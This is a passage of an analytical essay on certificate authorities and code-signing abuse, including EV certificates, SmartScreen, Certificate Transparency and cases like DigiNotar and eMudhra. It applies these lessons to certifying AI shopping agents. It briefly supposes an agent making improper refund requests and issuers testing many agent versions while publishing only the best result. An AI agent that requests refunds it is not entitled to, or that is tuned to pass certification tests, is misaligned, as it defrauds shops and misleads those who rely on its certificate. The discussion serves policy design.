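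The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because it covers a service whose more expensive plans moved customers up the queue. Fox Tempest's certificates lasted only 72 hours. *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signature with a trusted timestamp stays valid after the certificate expires, so 72 hours is long enough for signing. Short lifetimes should work better for agents, since an agent needs a valid certificate for every new order, though it can still place many orders in 72 hours.

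Another group got its certificates by breaking into a CA. In April 2026, an attacker sent DigiCert's support staff a malicious file disguised as a customer's screenshot. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that the attacker then found the codes needed to collect EV certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered. DigiCert linked 27 certificates to the attack. The companies named in them had passed DigiCert's checks honestly, so stricter checks on applicants would not have prevented the theft.

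### How they passed the checks

CAs discussed these problems with outside investigators in October 2025. The CA/Browser Forum's *2025-10-17 Minutes of the Code Signing Certificate Working Group* (2025) record their answers without naming the speakers. According to the minutes, most abuse came from shell companies or impersonators of real companies. Theft was relatively rare because a large campaign needs a steady supply of new certificates.

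The participants described how criminals had adapted to particular rules:

- Companies less than three years old face extra checks. Some criminals register a company, wait until it is three, and then apply for as many certificates as they can.
- CAs added video calls to confirm that applicants were real people. Abuse fell at first, and then criminals hired people to appear on the calls. Investigators noticed different applicants sitting in front of the same background.
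- Publishers must keep their keys on hardware. Criminals had the devices delivered by taxi or courier, or used cloud services that didn't need them.

Each rule still helped somewhat by adding expense and keeping out less capable criminals. But the participants thought no realistic set of checks would exclude a well-funded group, and most wanted more effort put into finding abuse and revoking certificates quickly.

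How long a certificate was valid had been a fairly good, if accidental, signal of abuse. About 95% of abused certificates in one participant's data were valid for a single year. Criminals expected to lose their certificates early and saw no reason to pay for three years, while honest businesses often paid for all three. A rule limiting every certificate to one year would remove that clue. The clue worked partly because nobody rewarded longer certificates. If Windows had started trusting three-year certificates more, criminals would presumably have bought them.

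### Whether the privilege ended in 2019 or 2024

Microsoft eventually stopped giving EV-signed programs a good reputation automatically, but sources disagree by about five years on when. Lawrence (2026), who works on Microsoft's security software but blogs in a personal capacity, says in *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* that the practice lasted from about 2013 to about 2019. He gave the same end date in *Authenticode in 2024*. In *Windows Apps PSA*, Jeffery dates the change to 2024. He founded ToDesktop, whose customers distribute desktop apps.

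The two dates probably belong to different changes. Microsoft's *Program Requirements* state that the company would no longer recognize EV code-signing certificates from February 2024, and would treat all code-signing certificates equally from August. These rules apply to Microsoft's root program, which is separate from SmartScreen's reputation scores, and Microsoft could have stopped favoring EV in SmartScreen years earlier.

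In February 2024, Microsoft (2024) told CAs that it would remove the EV identifiers from its list of trusted roots that August. By October, according to *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation* (Sokol, 2024), it had tentatively postponed the removal until February 2025 because people inside and outside the company wanted more time. The 2024 announcement concerned dropping the tier from the root program, and about 2019 is the better date for the end of the SmartScreen privilege.

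Many developers didn't hear about the earlier change. In June 2021, Andy You still advised a developer that EV brought an immediate reputation, in an accepted answer on Microsoft's forum (*Reputation with OV certificates and are EV certificates still the better option?*). Jeffery reports a recent increase in warnings on EV-signed apps, which fits poorly with the 2019 date. SmartScreen may have become stricter again later, or the privilege may have faded over several years.

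If EV certificates stopped earning automatic trust in 2019, Black Basta was still paying $4,000 for them four years later. The gang may have been as badly informed as the forum. It may also have wanted them because a valid signature of any grade can help malware get past antivirus software. Either way, the trade continued after the privilege ended. In *Reading the certificate leaves*, Walton (2026) counts 115 certificates used since 2024 by a single criminal group, which he links to the DigiCert break-in. He still describes getting past SmartScreen as an important reason for signing malware.

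Microsoft still uses the tier for drivers that run in the core of Windows. The same *Program Requirements* that provide for equal treatment also require EV checks for anyone who signs these drivers. The certificate is only the first step, and Microsoft must sign the driver as well.

DigiCert's *Why is my EV-signed application showing Microsoft Defender SmartScreen warnings?* tells customers that EV no longer guarantees an advantage with SmartScreen. The remaining benefits it lists include strong identity checks, hardware protection for keys and "improved publisher trust visibility". Lawrence notes that the rules have required hardware for every code-signing certificate since 2023, so that protection no longer sets EV apart. Microsoft advises developers that paying extra for EV just to avoid the warnings "is no longer justified", though the tier "may matter for enterprise procurement".

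### Reputation earned by each file and publisher

SmartScreen now checks two records. The first is for the exact file, identified by its hash, and depends on whether people have downloaded and run it without signs of harm. The second is for the certificate that signed the file. Each new version of an unsigned program has a new hash, so it starts with no record. A signed program can benefit from the good record of the publisher's earlier programs, but the certificate loses that record if SmartScreen finds that one of them is malicious.

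Microsoft publishes no exact threshold, but says that a new file may need several weeks and hundreds of clean installations before the warnings stop. This is a problem for small developers, whose first customers see the same kind of warning whether the developer bought an EV certificate or an ordinary one. Microsoft suggests avoiding the warnings by distributing the program through its own store.

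Criminals can build a reputation too, and the seller who charged double in 2017 was selling one. But under EV, a criminal with a false identity could be trusted before signing any program. Now the criminal has to spread harmless software first, and loses the resulting reputation once someone detects the malware.

The weak point is detecting abuse. On the forums that Kozák and colleagues studied, sellers told users that CAs took "ages" to revoke an abused certificate. Walton describes a certificate that signed one gang's malware in April 2024 and another gang's almost a year later, days before it expired. In Zhao and colleagues' data, CAs had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates that had signed malware. This figure may be unfair to CAs, because nearly half of the study's 43,286 abused certificates were attached to invalid signatures, which attackers can make by copying a certificate from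 someone else's software. A CA has no reason to revoke a copied certificate if its owner still controls the key.

A shop could treat agents similarly. Suppose Harbour Books limits a new agent to $100 of unsettled orders and raises the limit to $1,000 after the agent has paid for $2,000 of books without a dispute. A dishonest operator could buy the $2,000 of books, resell them for 70% of the price and lose $600. It could then order another $1,000 of books, falsely claim that they never arrived, collect the refund and resell them for $700. The scheme would still lose money, because the remaining $100 is less than the cost of a new company and certificate.

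Suppose that 20 shops share their records and each gives the agent a $1,000 limit because of its history at Harbour Books. For the same $600 loss, the operator can now steal $20,000 of books and resell them for $14,000. Shared reputation saves honest agents from starting again at each shop, but it needs a shared limit as well. Microsoft can manage something like this because it sees files on a huge number of computers. A bookseller knows only about its own orders, so a payment network or a company that handles traffic for many websites would probably have to do it.

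Agents are also harder to track than files. Two files with the same hash are the same program, but an agent can keep its name, key and good record after its operator switches models.

### Cyber Essentials and government contracts

A purchasing rule can make a tier matter even when no software reads it. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 to certify that organizations have five basic defenses against common attacks: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the organization's systems.

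Since October 2014, central government has required suppliers to hold the certificate for certain contracts, such as those that involve handling citizens' personal information. Suppliers that want these contracts can't ignore the certificate, and the officials who check for it don't need to understand firewalls. The scheme therefore meets the conditions of notice and use about as well as SmartScreen did.

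The government's most striking evidence that the scheme works is that organizations with the controls make 92% fewer cyber insurance claims. Claims are better evidence than a survey of whether certified companies feel safer, because a claim usually means something went wrong. But companies that chose to get certified were probably more careful to begin with.

Selection alone could produce the whole figure. Suppose that careful companies make 0.5 claims per 100 companies a year, careless ones make 8, and certification has no effect on either. If every certified company is careful and four-fifths of the uncertified ones are careless, the certified group makes 0.5 claims per 100 companies and the uncertified group makes 6.5. The certified group then has 92% fewer claims. The true effect of certification is unlikely to be zero, since installing updates does block attacks, but the comparison can't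 separate that effect from selection.

A certificate that merely picks out companies that were already careful would still help a government department choose a supplier that is unlikely to lose its data, and help an insurer set a price. But this selection is a problem for anyone claiming that certification makes companies safer.

It becomes a problem for the department once the certificate is compulsory, because careless companies then have a reason to get certified. If they can do so without changing much, the certified group will come to resemble everyone else. In the example, if careless companies grew to half of the certified group, the group's claims would rise from 0.5 to 4.25 per 100. Evidence from companies that volunteered is therefore a poor guide to how a certificate will perform after a purchasing rule makes it valuable.

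The hands-on tests in Cyber Essentials Plus should remain more reliable than a questionnaire, because an assessor can see whether a computer is missing its updates. The government could test this by comparing claims in the two tiers among suppliers that had to get certified, grouping companies by size and industry. The same comparison would work for AIUC-1 if banks began requiring it from suppliers of AI agents.

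### What websites and payment networks check today

Some websites already read agents' credentials automatically. Web Bot Auth is a method that engineers at Cloudflare and other companies have been developing through the IETF. Cloudflare handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, so it can introduce a check to a great many of them at once. The method works in four steps:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
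2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address where the public key can be found.
3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the key and checks the signature and its expiry time.
4. The website decides whether to admit the agent, limit it or turn it away.

OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's requests in this way in 2025. The signature is a large improvement on the usual practice, in which a bot states its name in text that any other bot can copy. But it establishes only that the request came from someone who holds the key published at a particular address. This is close to what a DV certificate establishes for a website, and the signature has no tiers and makes no promise about conduct. Website owners still have to decide which operators to accept. They can also slow down or block a signed agent that makes too many requests,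 based on what it does rather than on its credential.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, builds on the same kind of signature. As Visa described it at launch, a shop can use the signature to check that Visa has approved the agent and whether the agent has come to browse or to pay. The signature applies to one shop and expires quickly, so a thief can't copy it and use it elsewhere. The agent can also pass on information that helps the shop recognize the customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced earlier that year, also requires agents to register before they can pay.

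Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds evidence that the customer permitted the purchase. The customer signs a statement of what the agent may buy, or approves a particular basket of goods, and the shop can keep the signed record in case of a dispute. The shop's software can compare that record with the order, so whether it accepts the order no longer depends only on who sent the agent.

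These systems therefore check identity, approval by a payment network and the customer's permission. None of those checks measures how often the agent makes mistakes or how easily someone can trick it. A payment network may consider these things before approving an agent, but the shop receives only the result.

Lists of participating companies are a poor measure of adoption, because a shop can install the software and still accept every order, signed or not. Better measures would be the share of orders that arrive with a valid signature and the number that shops refuse or limit because the signature is missing.

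If shops start letting signed agents through, as SmartScreen did with EV-signed programs, a signature will be worth paying for. Under the Sharif draft, the certificate worth buying would be one with trust level 3, which permits purchases.

A fraudster may not need to obtain a certificate. Fox Tempest's customers never held one; they uploaded their malware and got it back signed. An agent service open to the public could unintentionally work the same way. The fraudster would open an account, ask the agent to buy something, and let the service sign the order. The signature would be valid and the operator's name correct, but the shop would know only which company runs the agent, not who is using it.

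## Wrongly issued certificates and who caught them

Criminals kept signing malware partly because CAs were slow to notice and revoke the certificates behind it. Website certificates have a better record. Since 2011, browser makers have stopped trusting a series of CAs that broke the rules, including one of the largest in the world. They acted mostly on evidence from outsiders, because the CAs' auditors seldom found a serious problem first.

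Misissuance means issuing a certificate that breaks the rules the certificate authority (CA) agreed to, whether or not it harms anyone. Examples range from a forged certificate for Gmail to a genuine certificate that lacks a required web link. Browser makers require CAs to have a yearly outside audit, usually under the WebTrust scheme.

### Gmail users in Iran

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued ordinary website certificates and government-accredited ones. In 2011 a hacker broke in and created 531 fraudulent certificates, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. One of them worked for any address ending in google.com. Someone who held it and controlled part of a network could pose as Gmail and read users' email while the users' browsers showed a normal padlock.

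DigiNotar noticed the break-in that July. Its parent company, VASCO, later said an outside audit had concluded at the time that DigiNotar had revoked all the fraudulent certificates, but the Google certificate was still valid. The security firm Fox-IT investigated afterward and found no antivirus software and inadequate passwords and logging. The security training organization SANS reports that parts of the logs on some servers were missing, so DigiNotar didn't know which certificates it had issued.

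Chrome warned a Gmail user in Iran about the certificate because DigiNotar wasn't on the browser's built-in list of CAs allowed to issue certificates for Google's own sites. The user drew attention to the certificate by asking about the warning on a Google forum. The certificate became public on August 29, and DigiNotar revoked it that evening, according to Fox-IT's *Interim Report*.

Since August 4, requests to check the certificate's status had come from about 300,000 IP addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran. The number of victims could be higher or lower, because people can share an address or use more than one. *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, says the eavesdropping lasted almost two months and criticizes DigiNotar for not reporting the attack immediately. Google, Microsoft and Mozilla permanently blocked DigiNotar's certificates, and the company soon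 went bankrupt.

The discovery depended on luck, because Chrome's built-in list didn't protect most websites. The hacker also had certificates for Yahoo and other well-known sites, according to Threatpost's *Final Report on DigiNotar Hack Shows Total Compromise of CA Servers*.

### How a public log exposes a bad certificate

Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search. It works in five steps:

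1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft of it, called a pre-certificate, to several logs. The draft contains a marker that stops browsers from accepting it.
2. Each log returns a signed receipt with the date and time. The log's operator must then publish the entry, usually within a day.
3. The CA puts the receipts in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects the certificate if it doesn't have enough receipts from logs the browser recognizes.
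5. Domain owners, researchers and rival CAs search the published entries. If Harbour Books finds a certificate for its domain that it never ordered, it can ask the CA to revoke it.

To deter a log's operator from removing an entry that might be embarrassing, the log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash covers the whole log. Changing any entry changes that final hash, so outsiders who saved the original can detect the change. To prove that a certificate is in a log with *n* entries, the operator has to supply only about log₂ *n* hashes, or about 30 for a log with a billion entries.

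The log's operator doesn't check whether a certificate is accurate. The system works because Harbour Books knows which certificates it ordered and has a reason to look for others.

### Symantec's certificate for google.com

On September 14, 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand issued an EV pre-certificate for google.com that Google had neither requested nor authorized, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). Google found it in the public logs, where Chrome had required EV certificates to be recorded since that January. Chrome did not yet require logging for the lower tiers, so Google might never have found a DV certificate for the same domain. EV was useful here because its certificates were public, a benefit that doesn't depend on shoppers noticing anything.

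Symantec said the certificates were only for testing, SecurityWeek's *Google Tells Symantec to Improve Digital Certificate Security* reports. Its annual audits hadn't exposed the practice. Symantec investigated and found 23 test certificates for domains belonging to Google, Opera and three other organizations, according to Slashdot's *Google Threatens Action Against Symantec After Botched Investigation*. Google quickly found more that Symantec had missed.

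An auditor who checks only a sample could easily miss a problem of this size. If an auditor examines a random 3% of a CA's certificates, the chance of picking at least one of *k* bad ones is about 1 − 0.97^*k*, which is 3% for a single bad certificate and 50% for 23. After picking a bad one, the auditor would still have to realize that Google hadn't ordered it, which Google could see immediately.

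In January 2017, a researcher found more suspicious Symantec certificates in the logs. Some came from companies that Symantec had allowed to check applicants on its behalf, including CrossCert, the issuer named in Sharif's sample agent certificate. That March, Google said the problem affected at least 30,000 certificates, counting every one that had depended on partners it no longer trusted. Symantec called this exaggerated and put the number at 127, counting only those it had identified as wrongly issued.

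Symantec sold its certificate business to DigiCert later that year. Chrome began rejecting the older Symantec certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October, about three years after Google found the pre-certificate.

### The certificates missing from DigiCert's audit

The fault in DigiCert's case was almost entirely paperwork. Some of its subordinate CAs had issued EV certificates although the auditor's EV report didn't list them. Vumetric's *Digicert will shovel some 50,000 EV HTTPS certificates into the furnace* (2020) quotes DigiCert's explanation that it used to list subordinate CAs by their planned use rather than by whether they could issue EV certificates.

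DigiCert (2020) dates the first of the issuing certificates involved to August 2013. On July 2, 2020, Rob Stradling, an engineer at the rival CA Sectigo, posted about the problem on Mozilla's public bug tracker. DigiCert started investigating that evening, and four days later it blocked new EV certificates from the subordinate CAs involved.

DigiCert said there was "no security threat", but the EV rules still required it to revoke the certificates by Saturday, July 11. The following Monday, more than 2,300 sites were still using a revoked EV certificate, which made them inaccessible in modern browsers, according to the internet research company Netcraft, quoted in *Thousands of shop bank and government websites shut down by EV revocation*. In a second incident report, DigiCert (2020) said it had discussed the operational risks with customers and would delay some revocations.

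DigiCert said that OV and DV certificates from the same subordinate CAs were unaffected. The affected shops had paid extra for a name that browsers no longer displayed, and some went offline because of a rule that applied only to EV certificates.

### Entrust's missing web link

In 2024, Entrust, one of the oldest CAs, turned out to have issued thousands of EV certificates without a required link to its published practices. The omission didn't let anyone impersonate a website. But Entrust kept issuing the certificates for a time after learning of the problem and resisted revoking them.

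In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust blames a misinterpretation of the rules and admits that its attempts to fix it created further misissuances, which it calls "non-security related". Ristić (2024), in *Entrust in Trouble*, traces the company's persistent problems to 2020. The incident reports were on Mozilla's bug tracker, so outsiders could see the pattern without a confidential audit by comparing what Entrust had promised after one incident with what it did in the next.

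Google announced on June 27, 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments to improve, as quoted by DigiCert on a page aimed at Entrust's customers. According to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), Chrome would start blocking the new certificates on November 12. Entrust later sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

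### A private key that was the number four

The most serious recent case began on April 30, 2025, when staff at eMudhra, an Indian CA, created keys for eight subordinate CAs. According to the company's preliminary account, quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), the staff created sound keys and then rehearsed exporting them to data centers in the United States and Europe. A flaw in the script produced a second, much weaker set under the same labels, and eMudhra's root CA signed certificates for the weak set by mistake.

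Greig (2026) reports in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* that one of the private keys was the number four. The keys should have been random 384-bit numbers, of which there are about 4 × 10¹¹⁵. In this kind of cryptography, a CA produces the public key by adding a standard point on a curve to itself as many times as the private key specifies. An attacker can repeat the additions and compare each result with the public key. If the private key is four, the attacker finds a match almost immediately and can then sign a certificate for any website.

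Other safeguards failed. Sectigo also signed the weak keys, which gave browsers a second reason to trust them. The industry's common tools for checking certificates didn't test for elliptic-curve private keys this small, according to *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026). The certificates had been public for about 18 months, so at least one yearly audit should have covered that period. The company appointed KPMG as an outside reviewer only after the discovery.

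A researcher known as Wayne found the keys. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), Wayne used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here". Anyone could check the signatures to confirm that Wayne had the keys, without trusting Wayne or waiting for eMudhra to agree.

Chrome's security team received the report at 18:05 UTC on October 17, 2026, according to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026). Mozilla's Dennis Jackson wrote in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* that Mozilla received it at 20:06 and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59. Apple started blocking them on October 19 and Microsoft on October 20.

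The public logs also helped to show that users of Chrome, Edge, Firefox and Safari could not have been attacked with forged certificates from these subordinate CAs. Those browsers required log receipts, and the logs contained no entries from these CAs. Much other software doesn't require receipts, and nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it.

This gap matters for AI agents because many of them fetch data and code with the same command-line tools that developers use. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* warns that the versions of curl and git on a Mac could still accept the certificates until a future software update. A macOS update on October 26 didn't fix the problem, and it undid the manual workaround. A person using Safari was therefore better protected than an agent using curl on the same computer.

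Mozilla sent eMudhra a list of questions and asked for a first reply within 24 hours, but had received none three days later. eMudhra blamed the delay on attention from social media, investors and customers, which the Chrome Root Program said was not an acceptable reason. eMudhra also argued that the reporting rules allowed 14 days for a full report. Within a week of the discovery, it announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business.

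eMudhra still had another root certificate in Chrome, with no known weak keys. In November 2026, the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificates under this root that were first logged after November 16. eMudhra hadn't convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the keys already found. A CA has to keep earning its place in the root store, so Google didn't have to prove that this root was unsafe. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reported that Microsoft also withdrew its trust and that eight more eMudhra CAs had their certificates revoked.

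### Harmless faults and dangerous ones

| CA | Could outsiders impersonate a website? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Yes, and they did | Interception of Gmail in Iran |
| Symantec | Possibly, if the test certificates and keys had leaked | None reported |
| DigiCert | No | Websites went offline after the revocations |
| Entrust | No | None reported |
| eMudhra | Yes, with a short calculation | None known |

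DigiCert's and Entrust's faults were technical. Shoppers were not endangered by an auditor's incomplete list or a certificate that lacked a link. In DigiCert's case, fixing the fault did more visible damage than the fault itself.

There is still a good argument for taking technical faults seriously. Dangerous misissuance is rare, so a browser maker that waits for it will learn very little about most CAs. Small faults are common, and a CA's response to them shows whether it can find all affected certificates, replace them on time and keep its promises. A CA that takes months to revoke certificates over a missing link may be just as slow when criminals have a private key.

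But treating every fault as an emergency takes honest sites offline and may teach CAs to keep quiet about mistakes. It would be better to make the CA stop issuing faulty certificates at once, but give its customers longer to replace those that endanger nobody. Someone other than the CA would have to decide which faults are harmless, since a CA will nearly always describe its own mistake that way.

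### Why a large CA is harder to remove

When a browser removes a CA, that usually ends the CA's website certificate business. It also breaks the sites of customers who don't replace their certificates in time, and users may blame the browser.

Suppose one site in ten misses the deadline, and a user visits 50 sites a week. If the CA serves one site in a thousand, the user will see a broken site about once every four years. If the CA serves 30% of sites, roughly the share of valid certificates that Google attributed to Symantec in 2015, the user will see three broken sites every two weeks. The CA knows that some users would then switch browsers.

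The threat is therefore credible against a small CA. With a large one, a browser maker usually has to negotiate and act in stages, as Google did with Symantec. This can leave users exposed for years, although even a CA as large as Symantec eventually lost browsers' trust.

Log receipts make it easier to remove a CA gradually. The browser can keep accepting certificates logged before a certain date and reject all later ones, so customers buy from another CA at renewal. The CA can't backdate certificates to get around this, because the date comes from the log. Google took this approach with Entrust, and again with the Taiwanese CA Chunghwa Telecom and the Hungarian CA Netlock. Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* set a cutoff of July 31, 2025 for the latter two. Google's policy, described in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, is that a CA's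 value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of keeping it.

The scheduled cuts to certificate lifetimes will speed this up, because a removed CA's last certificates will stay in use for weeks instead of months. But a cutoff date doesn't help when someone has stolen or computed a CA's private key. The browser then has to block the CA immediately, which would be very disruptive for a CA used by 30% of the web.

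### Auditors who didn't do the work

The buyer of an AIUC-1 certificate or a SOC 2 report can't search a public log of everything the auditor approved, so they have to trust the auditor. Auditors can miss a problem by honest mistake, as in the cases above, or sign reports without doing the work.

In May 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the audit firm BF Borgers had failed to follow auditing standards in work used in more than 1,500 filings. Staff had copied old working papers and changed the dates. The firm and its owner agreed to pay $14 million and to stop auditing public companies, without admitting or denying the findings. Although BF Borgers audited financial accounts rather than software, investors in its clients depended on its work much as a company depends on a vendor's audit report.

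In the best-known recent case in software compliance, an anonymous writer in March 2026 accused Delve, an American startup whose customers included many AI companies, of supplying fabricated evidence and ready-made conclusions for auditors to approve. Delve denied it, saying it provided software and templates while independent auditors issued the reports. The accusation doesn't establish that any particular report was false, and a customer could have had good security even if its report was worthless.

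Both cases involve copying, which is easy to spot when someone can compare many reports. The writer who accused Delve relied on leaked documents to make that comparison. If auditors had to put every report, or at least its test results, in a public log, anyone could look for identical findings at unrelated companies.

In 2016, Mozilla also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, the auditor of the Chinese CA WoSign, after an investigation into WoSign, which had backdated certificates to avoid a deadline. The risk of such a ban gives auditors a reason to report findings their clients won't like. Sellers of AI agents can choose their auditors too, but no one has a comparable power to reject an auditor on behalf of all of an agent's buyers.

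### What an agent log could catch

A log of agent certificates would work well for identity claims. If someone obtained a certificate naming Harbour Books as an agent's operator, the shop could find it and report that it has no such agent. Others could check the named company against an official register, and could find certificates that break the format's rules, as Sharif's sample does.

Outsiders could check some capability claims by rerunning the benchmark, if the operator still offered the version of the agent the issuer tested.

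A false behavioral claim is much harder to catch. Suppose a certificate states that an agent won't request refunds it isn't entitled to. No register lists the agent's improper requests, and the evidence is scattered across the private records of the shops it visits. If the agent makes one improper request in 10,000 orders, a shop that handles 200 of its orders has only a 2% chance of seeing one. Across fifty such shops, the chance that at least one sees an improper request is 63%, but the others wouldn't know about it unless the shops shared records.

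Even a proven violation might not prove that the issuer did anything wrong. The issuer could say that the agent passed its tests, and the operator could say that it has since changed the model. Wayne's signatures could not be disputed in this way.

A scheme for certifying behavior would therefore have to create evidence that doesn't exist today. At a minimum, the log should contain:

- a hash of the exact setup that the issuer will test, including the model, instructions, tools and permissions, recorded before testing starts;
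- the number of tests of each kind and the number that the agent failed;
- incident reports from relying parties, with the agent's signed orders as evidence; and
- the issuer's public answer to each report, by a fixed deadline.

Recording the setup before each test would make it harder for an issuer to test ten versions and publish only the best result, because someone could ask about the nine log entries without results.

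Operators will reasonably object that full test records could reveal trade secrets or teach attackers which tricks work. The issuer could publish a hash of the records and show the records only to an independent reviewer. The reviewer could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the records, but it wouldn't show whether the tests were any good. Shops might also file false reports to avoid paying for goods or to damage a competitor's agent. A signed order proves what the agent asked for but not that a parcel arrived.

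Hood's planned public log would help with names and permissions but not much with behavior, because it has no place to record test results or incidents.

### Who could refuse an issuer's certificates

A log is of little use unless someone can act on what it shows. Browser makers do this well because they see the evidence, can block a certificate authority on a huge number of devices, and don't depend on it for income. No organization has all three advantages with AI agents.

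For purchases, payment networks such as Visa and Mastercard come closest to being able to catch wrongly certified agents, because they see disputes from many shops and can stop an agent from paying. However, they earn money when people buy things, so they might tolerate a certificate issuer whose agents cause some fraud but a lot of sales. They also don't see what an agent does when it answers customers' questions or edits a company's files.

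Cloudflare could reject an issuer's certificates on all the websites it serves, probably within hours. It can detect an agent sending too many requests, but it usually can't tell whether an order was honest. It would judge claims about identity better than claims about behavior.

Companies that develop AI models could refuse service to an operator with a false certificate. They might know more than anyone about what an agent did, but the operator is their customer and the fault may lie in their own model. AIUC could withdraw a certificate it had issued, as a CA can. An outside body would still have to decide when to stop trusting AIUC, as browser makers do with CAs.

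For agents that work inside companies, large buyers are the most plausible enforcers. A group of banks could agree on which issuers to accept, require them to publish incidents, and drop those that didn't. Smaller companies could use the same list, much as other software developers copy Firefox's list of trusted CAs.

Payment networks seem the best place to start, because shops already report disputed orders to them, and a false identity or an unauthorized purchase is relatively easy to prove. They should set the rules for removing an issuer, including a cutoff date like Chrome's, while every issuer is still small. If one issuer comes to certify a third of all shopping agents, removing it will be as slow as removing Symantec was.

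## What issuers owe when a certificate is wrong

When browser makers remove a CA, they protect future visitors but don't help a shopper who has already lost money to a site with a wrongly issued certificate. The shopper could try to recover the money from the CA that vouched for the site's owner, but CAs have promised very little to people who rely on their certificates. The threat of removal seems to have done far more than the threat of damages to keep CAs careful.

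### A floor of $2,000

An EV issuer promises relying parties that it followed the checking procedure. Under the August 2026 version of the CA/Browser Forum's EV rules, this includes taking "all steps reasonably necessary" to verify most of the details in the certificate. The issuer also promises to revoke the certificate when the rules require it.

A CA may cap what it pays for breaking these promises, but the cap must be at least $2,000 per subscriber or relying party for each EV certificate. This minimum applies only to "legally recognized and provable claims", so a shopper would have to find a law or contract that makes the CA liable, and then prove the loss, before being paid.

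In January 2015 the liability floor for EV certificates was $2,000, and OV and DV certificates had none. Kirk Hall of the security company Trend Micro proposed raising the EV floor to $10,000 and introducing floors of $5,000 for OV and $2,000 for DV. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 141* (2015), three of the five browser makers that voted were in favor, but only 8 of the 18 CAs were, short of the two-thirds the motion needed. Symantec voted against the motion, although one of its employees had endorsed it.

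EV issuers must also carry at least $2 million of general liability insurance and $5 million of professional liability insurance, unless they have $500 million in liquid assets and insure themselves. Hall's motion would have dropped these requirements as "not well suited" to their purpose. That is a fair criticism of the general liability policy, which mainly covers injuries, property damage and harms such as libel, whereas people harmed by a wrong certificate usually lose money or privacy.

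Professional liability insurance is a better fit, but in notes circulated by the CA/Browser Forum (2014), an insurance adviser warned that a policy would have to describe EV certificates and the possible claims specifically. He also favored limiting the total damages from any one bad certificate, so that a single mistake wouldn't bankrupt the CA.

### Warranties that hardly anyone could claim

Many CAs also advertise a warranty. SSL.com's *Purchasing Policy and Relying Party Warranty Coverage* offers up to $10,000 against misissuance even on its cheapest DV certificate, compared with a floor of zero. The conditions are strict. Under SSL.com's *Relying Party Warranty*, the claimant must have completed an online credit card transaction in reliance on a valid certificate, and SSL.com must have failed to perform its own required checks. Comodo used nearly identical wording.

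These conditions rule out most online fraud. A phisher who controls a lookalike domain has a correctly issued DV certificate, and Ian Carroll's "Stripe, Inc" had a correctly issued EV certificate. A victim who typed in a password instead of a card number would also have no claim, and a victim whose bank reversed the card payment might have no loss left to claim.

The warranty's limit also applies to all victims together. Suppose a swindler with a wrongly issued certificate takes $400 from each of 100 people. SSL.com pays claims in the order it receives them, so a $10,000 limit would reimburse the first 25 people to claim and leave the other 75 with nothing. Helme found that the limit in Symantec's warranty didn't increase with the number of victims either.

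Helme also criticized DigiCert for setting conditions that consumers would never meet. In an early agreement, DigiCert (2006) told people to read the terms before relying on a certificate, and prohibited anyone who disagreed with them from relying on one. But a browser relies on the certificate before the page loads, so a visitor would have had to find and read the agreement before visiting the site.

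Public evidence of a CA paying a shopper under one of these warranties is hard to find. CAs may have made few mistakes that the warranties cover. But under these conditions, they would make hardly any payments even if such mistakes were common.

### When it pays to skip the check

Suppose a proper check for an EV certificate costs a CA $150 and a careless one costs $30. For every 100 certificates, careless checking lets through one extra fraudster, who takes $20,000 from shoppers. The extra $120 spent on a proper check therefore prevents an average of $200 in fraud, so it is worth spending.

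But the CA saves the $120, while the shoppers lose the $200. If victims recover their money from the CA in one case out of 20, the CA pays an average of only $10 per certificate. Damages alone would make the proper check worthwhile for the CA only if victims recovered their money in more than 60% of cases.

Now suppose that the CA's business is worth $20 million, that it would lose all of this if browsers removed it, and that careless checking creates a 15% chance of removal each year.

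| Effect of careless checking | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Saving to the CA | $2.4 million |
| Extra losses to shoppers | $4 million |
| Damages the CA expects to pay | $200,000 |
| Expected cost of removal by browsers | $3 million |

The threat of removal from browsers is enough to make this CA careful, as long as the chance of removal is above 12%. The damages aren't enough. Removal is a stronger threat because the CA would lose the profit on all its certificates, including the ones it issued correctly.

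But a CA that is already failing has less to lose. If its business were worth only $2 million, a year of careless checking would save it more than it would lose by being removed, even if removal were certain.

### What DigiNotar cost its owner

DigiNotar is the best real test of this reasoning. VASCO, an American security company, bought it in January 2011 for €10 million, or $12.9 million (Lamandé, 2011, *VASCO Data Security Announces the Acquisition of DigiNotar B.V*). A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on September 20 of that year, 22 days after the fraudulent Google certificate became public.

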